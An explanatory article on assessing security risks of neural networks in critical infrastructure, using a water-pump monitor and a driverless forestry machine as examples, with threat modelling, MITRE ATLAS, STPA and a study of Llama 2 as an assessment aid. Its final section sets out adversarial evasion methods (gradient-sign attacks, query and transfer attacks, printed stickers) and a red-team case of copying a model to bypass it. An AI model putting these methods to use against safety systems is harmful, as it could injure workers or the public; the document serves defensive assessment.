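# Security risk assessment for neural networks and neurotechnology in critical systems

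## Neural networks and neurotechnology in critical systems

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data rather than hand-written rules. Such networks now help run power plants, waterworks, vehicles and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure people or stop a service. Security risk assessment means identifying how a network could fail, with or without an attacker, and estimating how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, so that the operator can decide how to respond. It also applies to neurotechnology, which includes devices that record or stimulate the nervous system, some of which use neural networks to interpret brain signals.

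A neural network can warn operators that a pump pushing drinking water from a treatment plant into a town's mains may be about to fail. Sensors measure the pump's vibration, bearing temperature, motor current, flow and outlet pressure. Once a minute, the network receives these five readings and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above a threshold such as 0.6, the operator's screen shows a warning, and the operator decides whether to switch to the standby pump.

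The weights determine how much each input counts. A toy version with two inputs and one computing unit is enough to show the arithmetic. Let x₁ be the vibration and x₂ the bearing temperature, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above its usual level. The unit computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b  and then  p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is a constant that also comes from the data, and p is the warning score. With w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = 0.8 and b = −3, a pump that vibrates two standard deviations above its usual level and runs one standard deviation hot has a score of about 0.69, so the warning appears. With normal vibration the score would be about 0.10 and the screen would stay blank. Real networks pass the results of many such units through further layers, and hold anything from thousands to billions of weights.

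Engineers set these weights through training. They collect past readings, mark the ones that came shortly before a breakdown, and run a program that adjusts the weights to fit the record. For each past case, the program computes a penalty, commonly L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where p is the network's score and y is 1 if the pump failed and 0 if it did not. For a pump that failed, a score of 0.69 gives a penalty of 0.37 and a score of 0.10 gives a penalty of 2.30. The program goes through the records repeatedly, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, until the penalty stops falling. The engineers then usually freeze the weights and run the network on new readings, which is called inference. An attacker can interfere with training by corrupting the records, or with inference by altering the live readings.

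### Where networks sit in a plant

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off an essential service. A pump with a neural network is part of a critical system if it supplies a town's drinking water, but not if it feeds an ornamental fountain. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples such as plant monitoring, autonomous robots and vehicles, and "digital twins" (live simulations of real equipment) used to keep data centres running in an emergency without overloading the local grid.

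Most critical systems in industry are operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and sensors that run physical processes. Engineers commonly describe OT with the Purdue model, a series of levels from the machinery up to the company's offices. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US civilian cybersecurity agency and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on AI in OT with seven other US and allied agencies. The guidance lists uses of AI at each level, and the table gives one for each.

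| Purdue level | Equipment | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply the data for training predictive models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers for one machine or line | A small pre-trained model on the controller detects local anomalies |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
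| 3, site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office and corporate IT | AI agents and language models improve business processes |

The pump network is at level 2. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models like this one are typically used at levels 0 to 3, while large language models are mostly used in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

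A model's level is a first indication of how much harm a wrong output could do. At level 1, a model may be part of the control loop, with no person between its output and a valve. The agencies warn that problems with AI that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. At level 3, a wrong prediction about a bearing changes a maintenance schedule, and a mechanic may well notice that the bearing is fine. But a model in the offices with a permanent connection to the plant gives an intruder a route to the machinery, even if the model's own outputs are harmless.

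### The two meanings of neurotechnology

The Purdue model, which divides control systems into levels, fits industrial plants but not brain implants, which can sense, compute and act within a few centimetres and have no control room.

In the narrow sense, neurotechnology means devices that record from or act on the nervous system. *Co-evolution of neurotechnology and AI* (Shenderyuk-Zhidkov, Maksimenko and Hramov, 2026) includes three groups: brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn recorded brain activity into commands for an external machine; neuromodulation, which acts on the nervous system with electrical current, magnetic pulses or other stimuli; and neuroimaging. Some systems combine recording with stimulation and adjust the stimulus to the state of the brain. Implanted electrodes give a more precise signal than sensors on the scalp, but they require surgery. Over time, the brain's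 glial cells can grow over them until recording becomes impossible, so an implant can lose its input without being attacked. The paper treats artificial intelligence as a separate field that increasingly overlaps with neurotechnology, for example when a learning algorithm decodes the movement that a patient intends.

Russian official usage of "neurotechnology" is sometimes broader. The clearest example is the current programme for "Neuronet", a state-backed effort to build a Russian neurotechnology market by 2035. The non-profit Tekhnologii Vozmozhnostei's *Programme for the Development of a Separate Direction of the National Technology Initiative* (2025), which runs to the end of 2026, divides that market into six segments. One covers prostheses, implants and neurorehabilitation. Another, "NeuroAssistant", covers virtual assistants that need no electrodes and help businesses and consumers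 find services and reconcile schedules. The segment for communications and marketing includes decision-support software.

This confirms that the term is used more broadly, but not that its definition is broader, because the programme groups neurotechnology and neural-network software in one market under one prefix without equating them. The Russian government's *Digital Economy of the Russian Federation* (2017) had already listed "neurotechnologies and artificial intelligence" as one of nine key technologies, also without treating them as synonyms. The ministry for digital development kept the narrow sense in its 2019 roadmap for that item. Filipova (2021) reports in *Neurotechnologies* that the roadmap's neurotechnology branch consisted of neuroprosthetics, neural interfaces, neurostimulation and neurosensing. A reader of a Russian risk document therefore has to check which product it concerns.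 The narrow sense is more useful for risk assessment because it separates devices that can directly injure their wearer, such as stimulators, from software that cannot, such as scheduling assistants.

### Securing networks, and using networks for security

The phrase "AI security" is similarly ambiguous. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile distinguishes three activities: securing AI systems, using AI to defend other systems, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Assessing the risks of a neural network belongs to the first.

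Titles are a poor guide to whether a paper assesses the risk to neural networks or uses them to assess the risk to other systems. Kozlov and Noga (2024), in *An Assessment of the Information Security Risk of Neural Networks under Various Attacks*, propose a way to rate the risk to networks. They combine the threat levels of many attacks through fuzzy logic and regression, and drop the attacks that barely affect the result. Parshenkova, Maksimova and Matveev (2024), in *Analysis of Information Security Risks at Critical Information Infrastructure Facilities*, use neural networks to analyze the risk to facilities. The two activities overlap when a network is used to detect intruders on a plant's computers. Intruders have a reason to attack that network to avoid detection, so it needs its own risk assessment.

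### Security, reliability and functional safety

The pump network can go wrong in at least three ways, which call for different evidence and different specialists.

If an intruder gets into the plant's computers and holds the vibration reading at its normal value while a bearing breaks up, the score stays low and no warning appears. This is a security failure because someone caused the wrong output on purpose.

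Now suppose that nobody interferes, but the plant fits a new impeller, which changes the pump's normal vibration. The network's old weights no longer suit the machine, and it misses a failing bearing. This is a failure of reliability, the probability that a system works correctly under its normal conditions of use. The slow loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data is called drift. False alarms are also reliability failures. At one reading a minute, a network processes 525,600 readings a year. If it wrongly raises a warning on one in a thousand, it will produce more than 500 false warnings, perhaps against two real breakdowns, and operators will soon stop checking them.

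Functional safety is the protection of people and property from physical harm caused by faulty equipment. Suppose the plant also relies on the network to stop the pump when a valve jams shut and the pressure climbs. The network's score comes out too low, so the pump keeps running and a pipe bursts beside a technician. The functional-safety failure is in the system as a whole, which had no other way to stop the pump. A simple pressure switch that cut the power would have prevented the accident despite the network's error.

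These categories overlap, since an intruder can also cause the burst pipe, but they are worth separating because their probabilities behave differently. Operating records give some idea of how often bearings fail or sensors go out of calibration. An attacker, by contrast, can choose when to act and repeat whatever worked. A network that errs once in ten thousand ordinary readings may err every time on readings that an attacker has prepared.

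In a security risk assessment, a threat is a person or event that could cause harm, together with the way it would do so, such as a former contractor who logs in remotely and changes sensor values, or a flood that shorts the sensor cabinet. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can use, such as the contractor's password, which nobody cancelled. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful event with the amount of harm. An unlocked account is the same vulnerability on the fountain pump as on the town's pump, but the risk is much smaller because tampering with the fountain would do less harm.

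Security specialists also ask which property of the information an attack would damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that it is there when needed. For the pump, a falsified vibration reading breaks integrity, and a crashed server breaks availability. A copied database of past flow rates breaks confidentiality. This hurts nobody directly, but CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that the operational data a plant gathers in one place for its models can help an attacker plan more precise physical damage. They add that a model trained on short-lived measurements may retain them in statistical form.

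### Why ordinary software security falls short

Much of software security consists of finding and correcting mistakes in code, such as a missing password check. Neural networks need this work as much as any other program because they run on ordinary servers with ordinary flaws. Access control and encryption protect them as they do other software, but neural networks also have a weakness that code review will not find.

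In the toy network above, vibration two standard deviations over normal gave a score of 0.69 and a warning. If someone lowers that one reading from 2 to 1.6, z falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score drops to 0.55, and the warning disappears. There is no bug to patch, because the code ran as its programmer intended. The engineers could lower the warning threshold to 0.5, which would cause more false alarms, or retrain the network, which may change its output on readings that it used to handle well. Anyone can find this weak spot on paper because the network has only two weights. Even the people who trained a network with millions of weights may be unable to explain why it gave a particular score, which makes such an error hard to diagnose.

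The other difficulty is knowing which outputs are correct. A conventional protective rule might be "stop the pump above 10 bar", which a tester can check at 9.9 and 10.1 bar. If each sensor in the five-input network distinguishes 1,000 values, there are 10¹⁵ possible combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about 32 years. Faster checking would not solve the problem, because nobody knows the right output for most of those combinations. Owners instead set overall targets. In a fictional business case for a network that predicts generator failures, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for warnings 30 days ahead, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A network could meet these targets over a year and still be wrong on a set of readings that an attacker chooses.

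NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, devotes an appendix to this contrast with traditional software, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes NIST's judgement that the risks of AI systems are "in many ways unique". That judgement holds for the gap between the behaviour critical infrastructure requires and the behaviour training produces, though it is a little strong for the pump network, since a water engineer would recognise most of its risks. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. With frozen weights, the pump network is literally deterministic, because identical readings always produce an identical score. (Language models often are not, because their developers usually build randomness into the answers.) The pump network's operator still lacks assurance about readings that differ slightly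 from any the engineers have tried.

An assessment has to supply as much of that assurance as it can, and it follows a sequence that also underlies the "map, measure and manage" functions of NIST's framework. The assessors first map where the pump network gets its readings, who can change its weights, and what its output can set in motion. They then identify the threats, including accidents as well as attackers, and gather evidence on each from tests with altered readings, maintenance logs and records of past incidents. They score every risk by likelihood and harm so that the operator can compare risks as different as a stolen database and a burst pipe. The operator then treats each risk by removing it, reducing it (with a separate pressure switch, for instance), passing part of it to an insurer or supplier, or accepting what is left. The assessors repeat the work whenever the engineers retrain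 the network, the plant changes the pump or someone discovers a new kind of attack, because any of these can make the earlier evidence out of date.

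## Mapping the system, its possible attackers and the harm they could do

Assessors need a description of the system before they can look for threats to it. The first half of an assessment produces that description and a list of ways the network could contribute to an injury or a stoppage. This work has six steps, but assessors often return to an earlier one because tracing the harm tends to reveal a component missing from the diagram.

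| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the boundary | Wiring and network plans, interviews with operators and mechanics | A data-flow diagram |
| List the assets | The diagram, supplier contracts, training records | An inventory that names an owner for each item |
| Divide the system | The inventory and a first guess at the worst harm | Zones, conduits and a target security level for each |
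| Profile the attackers | Past incidents, lists of staff and suppliers | Each attacker's goal, access and knowledge |
| Find the threats | All of the above and a catalogue of known attacks | Attack trees |
| Trace the harm | The control logic and the physics of the machine | Unsafe commands and the events that could cause them |

An imaginary driverless forwarder, a machine that carries cut logs out of a forest, is a useful example. A camera films the ground ahead, an onboard neural network scores each image for how likely it is to show a person, and a controller brakes when the score passes a threshold. A remote operator watches several such machines at once. The manufacturer sends new weights over the mobile phone network.

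### The boundary and the diagram

Assessors first decide which equipment, people and companies to examine and which to take as given. They then draw a data-flow diagram, with boxes for programs and devices, arrows for the data passing between them, and a dashed line wherever data cross from one party's control to another's.

The forwarder's most obvious data path runs from the camera through the neural network to the controller and the brakes. A longer path runs through the manufacturer. Every night the forwarder uploads the images that scored close to the threshold, the manufacturer adds them to its training data, and the forwarder receives new weights some weeks later. Anyone who can stand in front of the camera can therefore get images into the training data for every forwarder of that type.

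Because the machine is what the owner bought, assessors may draw the boundary around it and miss this loop. Copying the diagram from design drawings can also lead to mistakes, because the drawings will not show a modem that a technician fitted for one repair. Somebody therefore has to inspect the machine and record its actual network traffic.

### What a network adds to the inventory

Much of the inventory would look familiar to any IT department. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, sort the assets of a machine-learning system into five layers: data, software, storage, computing hardware and network equipment. Datasets and model parameters belong to the data layer, beside passwords and source code. The scheme has no place for sensors, which a network that runs machinery cannot do without. For the forwarder,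 the assessors would add these items to the usual servers and accounts:

- the training data, including the labels that mark where a person appears in each image;
- the weights, a single file that changes the machine's behaviour if someone replaces it;
- the preprocessing code, which prepares each image for the network;
- the retraining pipeline, meaning the scripts and servers that turn new images into new weights;
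- the camera, with its lens, its mounting angle and its cable;
- the manufacturer's update channel, including the key that signs each update.

Preprocessing code is easy to forget. A camera typically records brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the code may divide each number by 255 because the network learned from values between 0 and 1. If someone deletes the division, the network receives inputs 255 times too large and its scores become meaningless. Checking the weights file would not reveal the change.

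Suppliers can help by providing an "AI bill of materials", a full list of the artifacts and resources used to build a model. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a US non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends such a list and suggests that it include the history of each dataset. The catalogue assigns this measure to the stages up to model engineering, so the list does not cover a replacement camera that a mechanic fits two years later. The owner has to keep that part of the inventory.

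### Zones, conduits and security levels

The next step is to group the assets. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, uses "zone" for a group of assets with the same security needs and "conduit" for the communication channels between zones. On the forwarder, the brake controller and the emergency stop could form one zone, the camera and the computer running the neural network another, and the modem a third. The manufacturer's training servers would be a fourth, which the owner can influence only through a contract.

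Assessors then give each zone and conduit a target security level. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025), which applied the standard to forestry machines, describes levels ranging from the most basic protection to the most sophisticated. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker.

| Level | The zone should withstand |
|---|---|
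| SL 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| SL 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| SL 4 | A sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

The standard distinguishes the target level from the level a product can provide and the level the installation achieves. It also allows different levels for different security requirements. For example, the conduit from the camera to the network might need SL 3 for integrity but only SL 1 for confidentiality, because pictures of tree stumps need little secrecy.

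A security level does not measure probability or harm, and a report that uses it for either will mislead the owner. Grouping equipment into zones by department or supplier can put the emergency stop in the same zone as the neural network, so that one break-in can disable both. (Separating zones as a defence is part of risk treatment.) Some attacks on a neural network use no conduit. A jacket with a pattern that stops the network from recognising the wearer as a person works through the camera lens, so it is as effective against a zone at SL 4 as against one at SL 1.

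### Who might attack, and with what

An attacker's profile consists of a goal, a kind of access and a degree of knowledge. A protester who wants to halt the felling can walk up to the forwarder at night but probably knows nothing about its software. A dismissed technician may want revenge, still have a working password and remember the format of the camera's messages. A criminal group seeking a ransom would rather lock the site office's computers than attack the neural network, unless stopping the whole fleet would bring in more money.

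The attacker's knowledge needs the most care, and Foundjem and colleagues divide it into the usual three grades. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and has access to the model or its training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as an ordinary customer could.

These grades can change during an attack. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An attacker could prepare similarly to attack the forwarder by renting another machine of the same type and testing jackets in front of it for a month. Assessors who write "black-box"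 in the profile and assume the weights will stay secret will therefore rate such an attack as harder than it is.

Access to a model also covers more than logins. ATLAS includes physical access to the place where the model collects its data, so by that definition every hiker in the forest has some access to the model.

### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from an outcome that the attacker wants and works backwards to the steps that would bring it about. Some branches need only one of several steps (OR), while others need all of them (AND). For the outcome "the forwarder drives on although a person is in front of it", a small tree might have three branches:

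- The person's appearance makes the network miss them (a).
- The attacker takes over the manufacturer's update account (b) and gets altered weights past the signature check (c).
- The attacker feeds the network old images of an empty track. This requires entry to the onboard computer, either by opening its cabinet (d) or through the modem (e), and knowledge of the camera's message format (f).

In logical notation, with ∨ for OR and ∧ for AND, the outcome T is

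T = a ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ ((d ∨ e) ∧ f) = a ∨ (b ∧ c) ∨ (d ∧ f) ∨ (e ∧ f).

The right-hand side lists the four smallest sets of steps that succeed. A better lock on the cabinet blocks one of them, d ∧ f. If the camera signs its images with a secret key, knowing the message format no longer helps, which blocks both sets that include f. Step a works alone and requires no computer access, so it deserves attention even though it looks the least like hacking. It can also happen by accident if a worker wears dark green.

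An attack tree contains only the branches that somebody thought of. It is also of little use when its steps are as vague as "hack the network", because nobody can judge how difficult such a step would be. Assessors therefore compare their trees with a catalogue.

### The ATLAS catalogue

ATLAS groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as reconnaissance, initial access or impact. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The two specific to AI are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy.

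CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. The training body EC-Council gives 170 techniques without saying that this includes sub-techniques, so published counts of the same catalogue can differ by more than half. It also counts 35 defensive measures. MITRE's July release added several entries, including one on publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools for others to download.

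The entry most relevant to the forwarder is "Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015). An attacker can craft data that stop a model from correctly identifying what they contain, or can generate deepfakes to fool a model that expects genuine recordings. The purpose is to get past a task that depends on the model, such as malware detection, network scanning or biometric login. MITRE created the entry in May 2021 and last changed it in May 2026. The entry applies to "Predictive AI", the category for models that classify or forecast. Its maturity is "Realized", the highest of three grades of evidence, above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible".

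None of this mentions cameras on vehicles or injured people, so the assessors have to work out how it applies to the forwarder. They follow the entry's link to the technique for crafting adversarial data. MITRE D3FEND's *Craft Adversarial Data* defines this as modifying inputs so that they have the attacker's desired effect on the model, which may be a wrong label, a missed detection or even higher energy consumption. The attacker usually keeps the change too small for a human to notice, but doesn't have to. Subtlety hardly matters for the forwarder, because there may be nobody nearby to notice a strange jacket. The assessors write down "missed detection, through the lens, by anyone on site" and attach it to step a of the tree. They then go on to the next entry, and record the reason for each one they reject.

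A grade of "Realized" means that someone has used the technique in a real attack somewhere, not that an attack on a forwarder is likely. ATLAS also covers only part of the attack route. Branches b and e consist mostly of ordinary intrusion, for which assessors need ATT&CK. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the section on business computer systems had 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, and MITRE maintains a separate section for industrial control systems.

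### From a wrong output to an injury

Security tables often leave out physical harm. In *Ensuring the Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Neretin and Kharchenko (2022) analysed six kinds of attack with IMECA, a method that traces each attack from threat and vulnerability to consequence and countermeasure. They rated manipulated inputs and poisoned training data as high risks even after countermeasures. It helps that the method makes assessors fill in every column, but the table lists the consequence of both attacks as "loss of system integrity", which could apply equally to a spam filter or a twenty-tonne machine.

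One widely used method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, here an injury to a person in the forest. They then define the hazard, a state of the machine that could lead to that loss. In this case, the forwarder is moving while a person is within its stopping distance. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command the machine and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they check each command against the four ways that STPA says a command could be unsafe.

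| How the brake command goes wrong | Example on the forwarder |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The network misses a person and the machine drives on |
| It comes when it should not | The network takes a stump for a person, and hard braking on a steep slope makes the loaded machine slide |
| It comes too late | Images queue up on an overloaded computer |
| It ends too soon | The person crouches behind a log and the controller releases the brakes |

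At 2 metres per second, with half a second for processing and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the forwarder needs 3 metres to stop. It travels 1 metre while the computer processes the images and 2 metres while braking. If the images arrive two seconds late, it needs 7 metres. An attacker who only slows the computer down can therefore cause the same injury as one who fools the network.

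In the last stage of STPA, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command, whether attacks, faults or design errors. A missing brake command could come from a patterned jacket, mud on the lens, a stolen update key or a threshold that engineers set using summer images. Analysts should use one of the unsafe commands as the top event of the attack tree, which links the two analyses. In older methods such as failure mode and effects analysis, they examine how each component could fail. These methods suit pumps and relays, but they can miss accidents in which every component met its specification.

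The control structure also explains why a network that is nearly harmless as an adviser can be dangerous as a controller. Suppose the forwarder has a driver and its network only operates a warning light. If the network misses one person in 1,000, the driver overlooks one in 50, and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 50,000 cases. Without the driver, the machine misses one person in 1,000. If an attacker can make the network fail at will, an attentive driver still overlooks only one person in 50, but the driverless machine hits everyone who does not get out of the way.

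Analysts who rely on the driver to notice people the network misses should check that the driver is paying attention. Fog hides people from both cameras and drivers, so their errors are seldom independent. A driver who has learned to trust the warning light may overlook half of the people the network misses, which raises the share missed by both from one in 50,000 to one in 2,000. Although the manual calls the remote operator of a driverless fleet a supervisor, that person may do no better.

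### A trial with forestry experts

Gültekin and colleagues studied how specialists carry out these steps on real autonomous forestry machines, and whether a language model could help. The study was set in a European project with 52 partners, in which machines, shuttles and drones work together on remote sites. Twelve safety and security experts with 2 to 30 years of experience took part, eleven of them from one company.

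In the first round, the researchers interviewed three of the experts about what they needed. Identifying threats was the most important task, but it was difficult because forest sites are remote and complex and natural conditions are unpredictable. The experts also worried that an assessment might be incomplete, and wanted results that did not depend on who had carried it out. The researchers found no cybersecurity standard specific to forestry, so they worked from IEC 62443 and used a railway risk assessment as a model.

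For the second round, the researchers ran Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, on local hardware so that confidential data would not leave the project. The model could retrieve passages from 33 documents, including the railway assessment and material from ATT&CK. All twelve experts tried it for 10 to 15 minutes, judged a complete risk assessment it had generated, and answered interview and survey questions. They entered 65 prompts, 23 of them revisions of earlier ones. Seven experts asked it to identify the main assets and seven asked for threats, while only two asked for an attack tree. The figure for assets is partly due to the researchers having offered a starting prompt about assets.

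No expert rated the generated assessment as trustworthy. Eight found inaccuracies. The model's list of primary assets mixed functions, use cases and physical parts, whereas IEC 62443 expects core functions. Its figures for damage and risk seemed arbitrary. Nine experts said the assessment lacked basic content such as a system description, a diagram or details of the hardware. The model also tied each threat to a single machine, although an attack on a drone can affect the shuttle that depends on it. Its attack tree dealt with "unauthorized users" in general.

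The experts liked the model better as a critic. Nine saw value in having it review an assessment written by people, and four in brainstorming with it. One noted that its generic suggestions could include obvious risks that specialists overlook. Ten of the twelve said they would use the tool in their work, though three pointed out that checking its answers would take time.

This is useful evidence about what specialists want but weak evidence about what language models can do, because the researchers did not count how many real threats the experts found with and without the tool. Models have also improved greatly since Llama 2, so the inaccuracies may well be out of date. Even a better model, though, would need someone to inspect the machine and supply the missing hardware details.

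### When the list of attacks keeps growing

The experts' worry about completeness is hard to settle with a catalogue that changes every month. MITRE ATLAS (2021) held 47 techniques and sub-techniques when it launched in June 2021. It held 112 by September 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), and about 170 by May 2026. Its growth rose from a little over one entry a month to about seven. Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so an owner who reviews an assessment once a year could be twelve releases behind.

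The growth matters less for the forwarder than it appears from these numbers. Cunningham and Dotter say much of it covers language models and AI agents, and assessors can use the catalogue's platform labels to set aside entries that apply only to those. But no catalogue is complete, even when it is released. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 distinct threats, 26 from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They used GPT-4o to extract the details from more than 300 articles, and the results need checking by hand because the paper gives GPT-2, a transformer language model, as an example of a convolutional network.

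Assessors can estimate how much they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams search for threats separately. If one finds n₁, the other n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If the two teams list 20 and 15 threats, with 12 in common, the estimated total N is 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. With only 6 in common, N is 50 and about 21 are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently. If both have read ATLAS, their shared reading increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that few threats are missing, but a small one is still a good reason to keep searching.

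Assessors have a firmer test of completeness if they start from the harm. New attack techniques keep appearing, but the forwarder has one set of brakes, and STPA lists four ways in which a command to them can be unsafe. Any new attack would have to produce one of those four to injure a person through the brakes. Assessors can check that they have examined every command in all four ways, and that something other than the network limits the harm in each case. They need a separate list for data theft, which doesn't require an unsafe command.

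This works because the network can take so few actions. An AI agent with permission to run arbitrary commands on a site's computers can take far more, and the catalogue is growing fastest for agents. The owner has to restrict what such an agent can do before anyone can claim to have assessed it.

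## Attacks on the inputs of a running network

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained network gives a wrong output. Two examples are the patterned jacket in front of the forwarder and the vibration reading that an intruder lowers to silence the pump warning. The attacker doesn't change the weights, so inspecting the weights file won't reveal the attack. The difficulty depends mostly on which inputs the attacker can change and how much they can learn about the network.

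### How small changes add up

Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty L. An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the inputs to raise L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the list of inputs and x′ is the altered list. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the penalty grows as each input rises. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each rate, and ε is the size of the change. Every input therefore moves by the same small amount in the direction that raises the penalty.

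For the two-input pump network, the gradient for input i is (p − y)wᵢ. With a pump about to fail (y = 1) and a score of 0.69, the gradient is −0.31 × 1.5 = −0.47 for vibration and −0.31 × 0.8 = −0.25 for bearing temperature. Both are negative, so the attacker lowers both readings. With ε = 0.2, z falls from 0.8 to 0.34 and the score falls to 0.58, just under the warning threshold of 0.6. An attacker who could change only the vibration reading would need to lower it by about 0.26 to reach the threshold.

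The more inputs a network has, the less an attacker needs to change each one to shift the output. If n inputs have weights of average size m, changing each input by ε can move a linear score by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.05 per input, the linear score moves by 0.5, which would lower the pump's warning score from 0.69 to 0.57. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out. If each reading moved up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift in the linear score would be 0.05 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.016. A network can therefore tolerate sensor noise for years and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

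Goodfellow and colleagues tested a kind of network that normally misreads about 1% of handwritten digits. When they altered the digits with one gradient step, it misread 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack. The change was a quarter of the full brightness range, which is visible, but people can still read the digits. In a photograph, a change the size of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file made a larger network name the wrong object. Training on random noise hardly helped, as networks trained this way still misread 86% to 90% of the altered digits.

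A real network has many layers, and its gradient changes as the inputs move. The iterated form of the attack therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))), starting from x₀ = x

The step α is smaller than ε, and the clip function pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits this extension to Kurakin and colleagues (2016). For the same ε, the iterative attack usually does more damage than the single step but takes more computing.

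Researchers disagree about why deep networks are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed their nearly linear behaviour, which would make the εmn sum a fair guide. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation by following networks' outputs along straight lines between original and altered inputs. The outputs were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Assessors should therefore not use the sum to estimate how much change a deep network can withstand, although it is exact for a single unit like the pump's.

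Inconsistent names for attacks can also cause errors in an assessment. In their worked example of risk scoring, Kozlov and Noga list the "iterative gradient sign method" and the "basic iterative method" as separate attacks, although both names refer to the iterated step above. They also describe the basic iterative method as a change to training data. An assessor who copied their list would count one attack twice and look for it at the wrong stage.

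### Attacks without the weights

Calculating the gradient directly requires the weights. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see scores can estimate it by nudging one input at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)) / h

where f is the score and h a small number. The five-input pump network would need six queries, one for the original readings and one for each nudge. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values, so attackers on image networks try random patterns of change instead and keep those that move the score the right way. If the system reveals only its decision and not the score, they need many more attempts.

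The attacker can also build the altered input on a substitute network, either a public model or one the attacker trained on similar data, and hope that it transfers to the real network. Transfer works because networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, but it is less reliable than attacking the real network's own weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits built on its own weights, but 40.9% of those built on a second network that they had hardened against attack.

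| Route | What the attacker needs | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from the weights | A copy of the weights | The owner keeps the file secret |
| Repeated queries | Freedom to submit inputs and see the results | Somebody notices the failed attempts |
| Transfer | A substitute network, but no contact with the real one before the attack | The real network responds differently |

The forwarder can rent an identical machine and run a query attack on it in private, adjusting the inputs based on the machine's outputs. On a running plant, a failed query may set off an alarm, so an outsider is left with a transfer attack, which means crafting inputs that fool a substitute model and then using them against the plant's network.

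### From edited pixels to printed signs

Someone who has broken into the onboard computer can edit the numbers in an image. Someone standing in the road can only change what the camera sees, and the change has to survive printing, distance, viewing angle and sunlight. Attackers therefore give up the limit ε and restrict the change to an area such as a sticker, where it may be as garish as they like. They then choose the sticker δ that makes the average penalty as high as possible over many simulated views:

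choose δ to maximise the average of L(t(x + δ)) over views t

Each t is a different combination of distance, angle and lighting.

Eykholt and colleagues applied this idea to stop signs in 2018, and their black and white stickers became the standard example of a physical attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method succeeded in 63.5% of tests on the network it was designed for and 18.9% of tests on others. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car, but this did not establish whether such attacks worked on cars in general.

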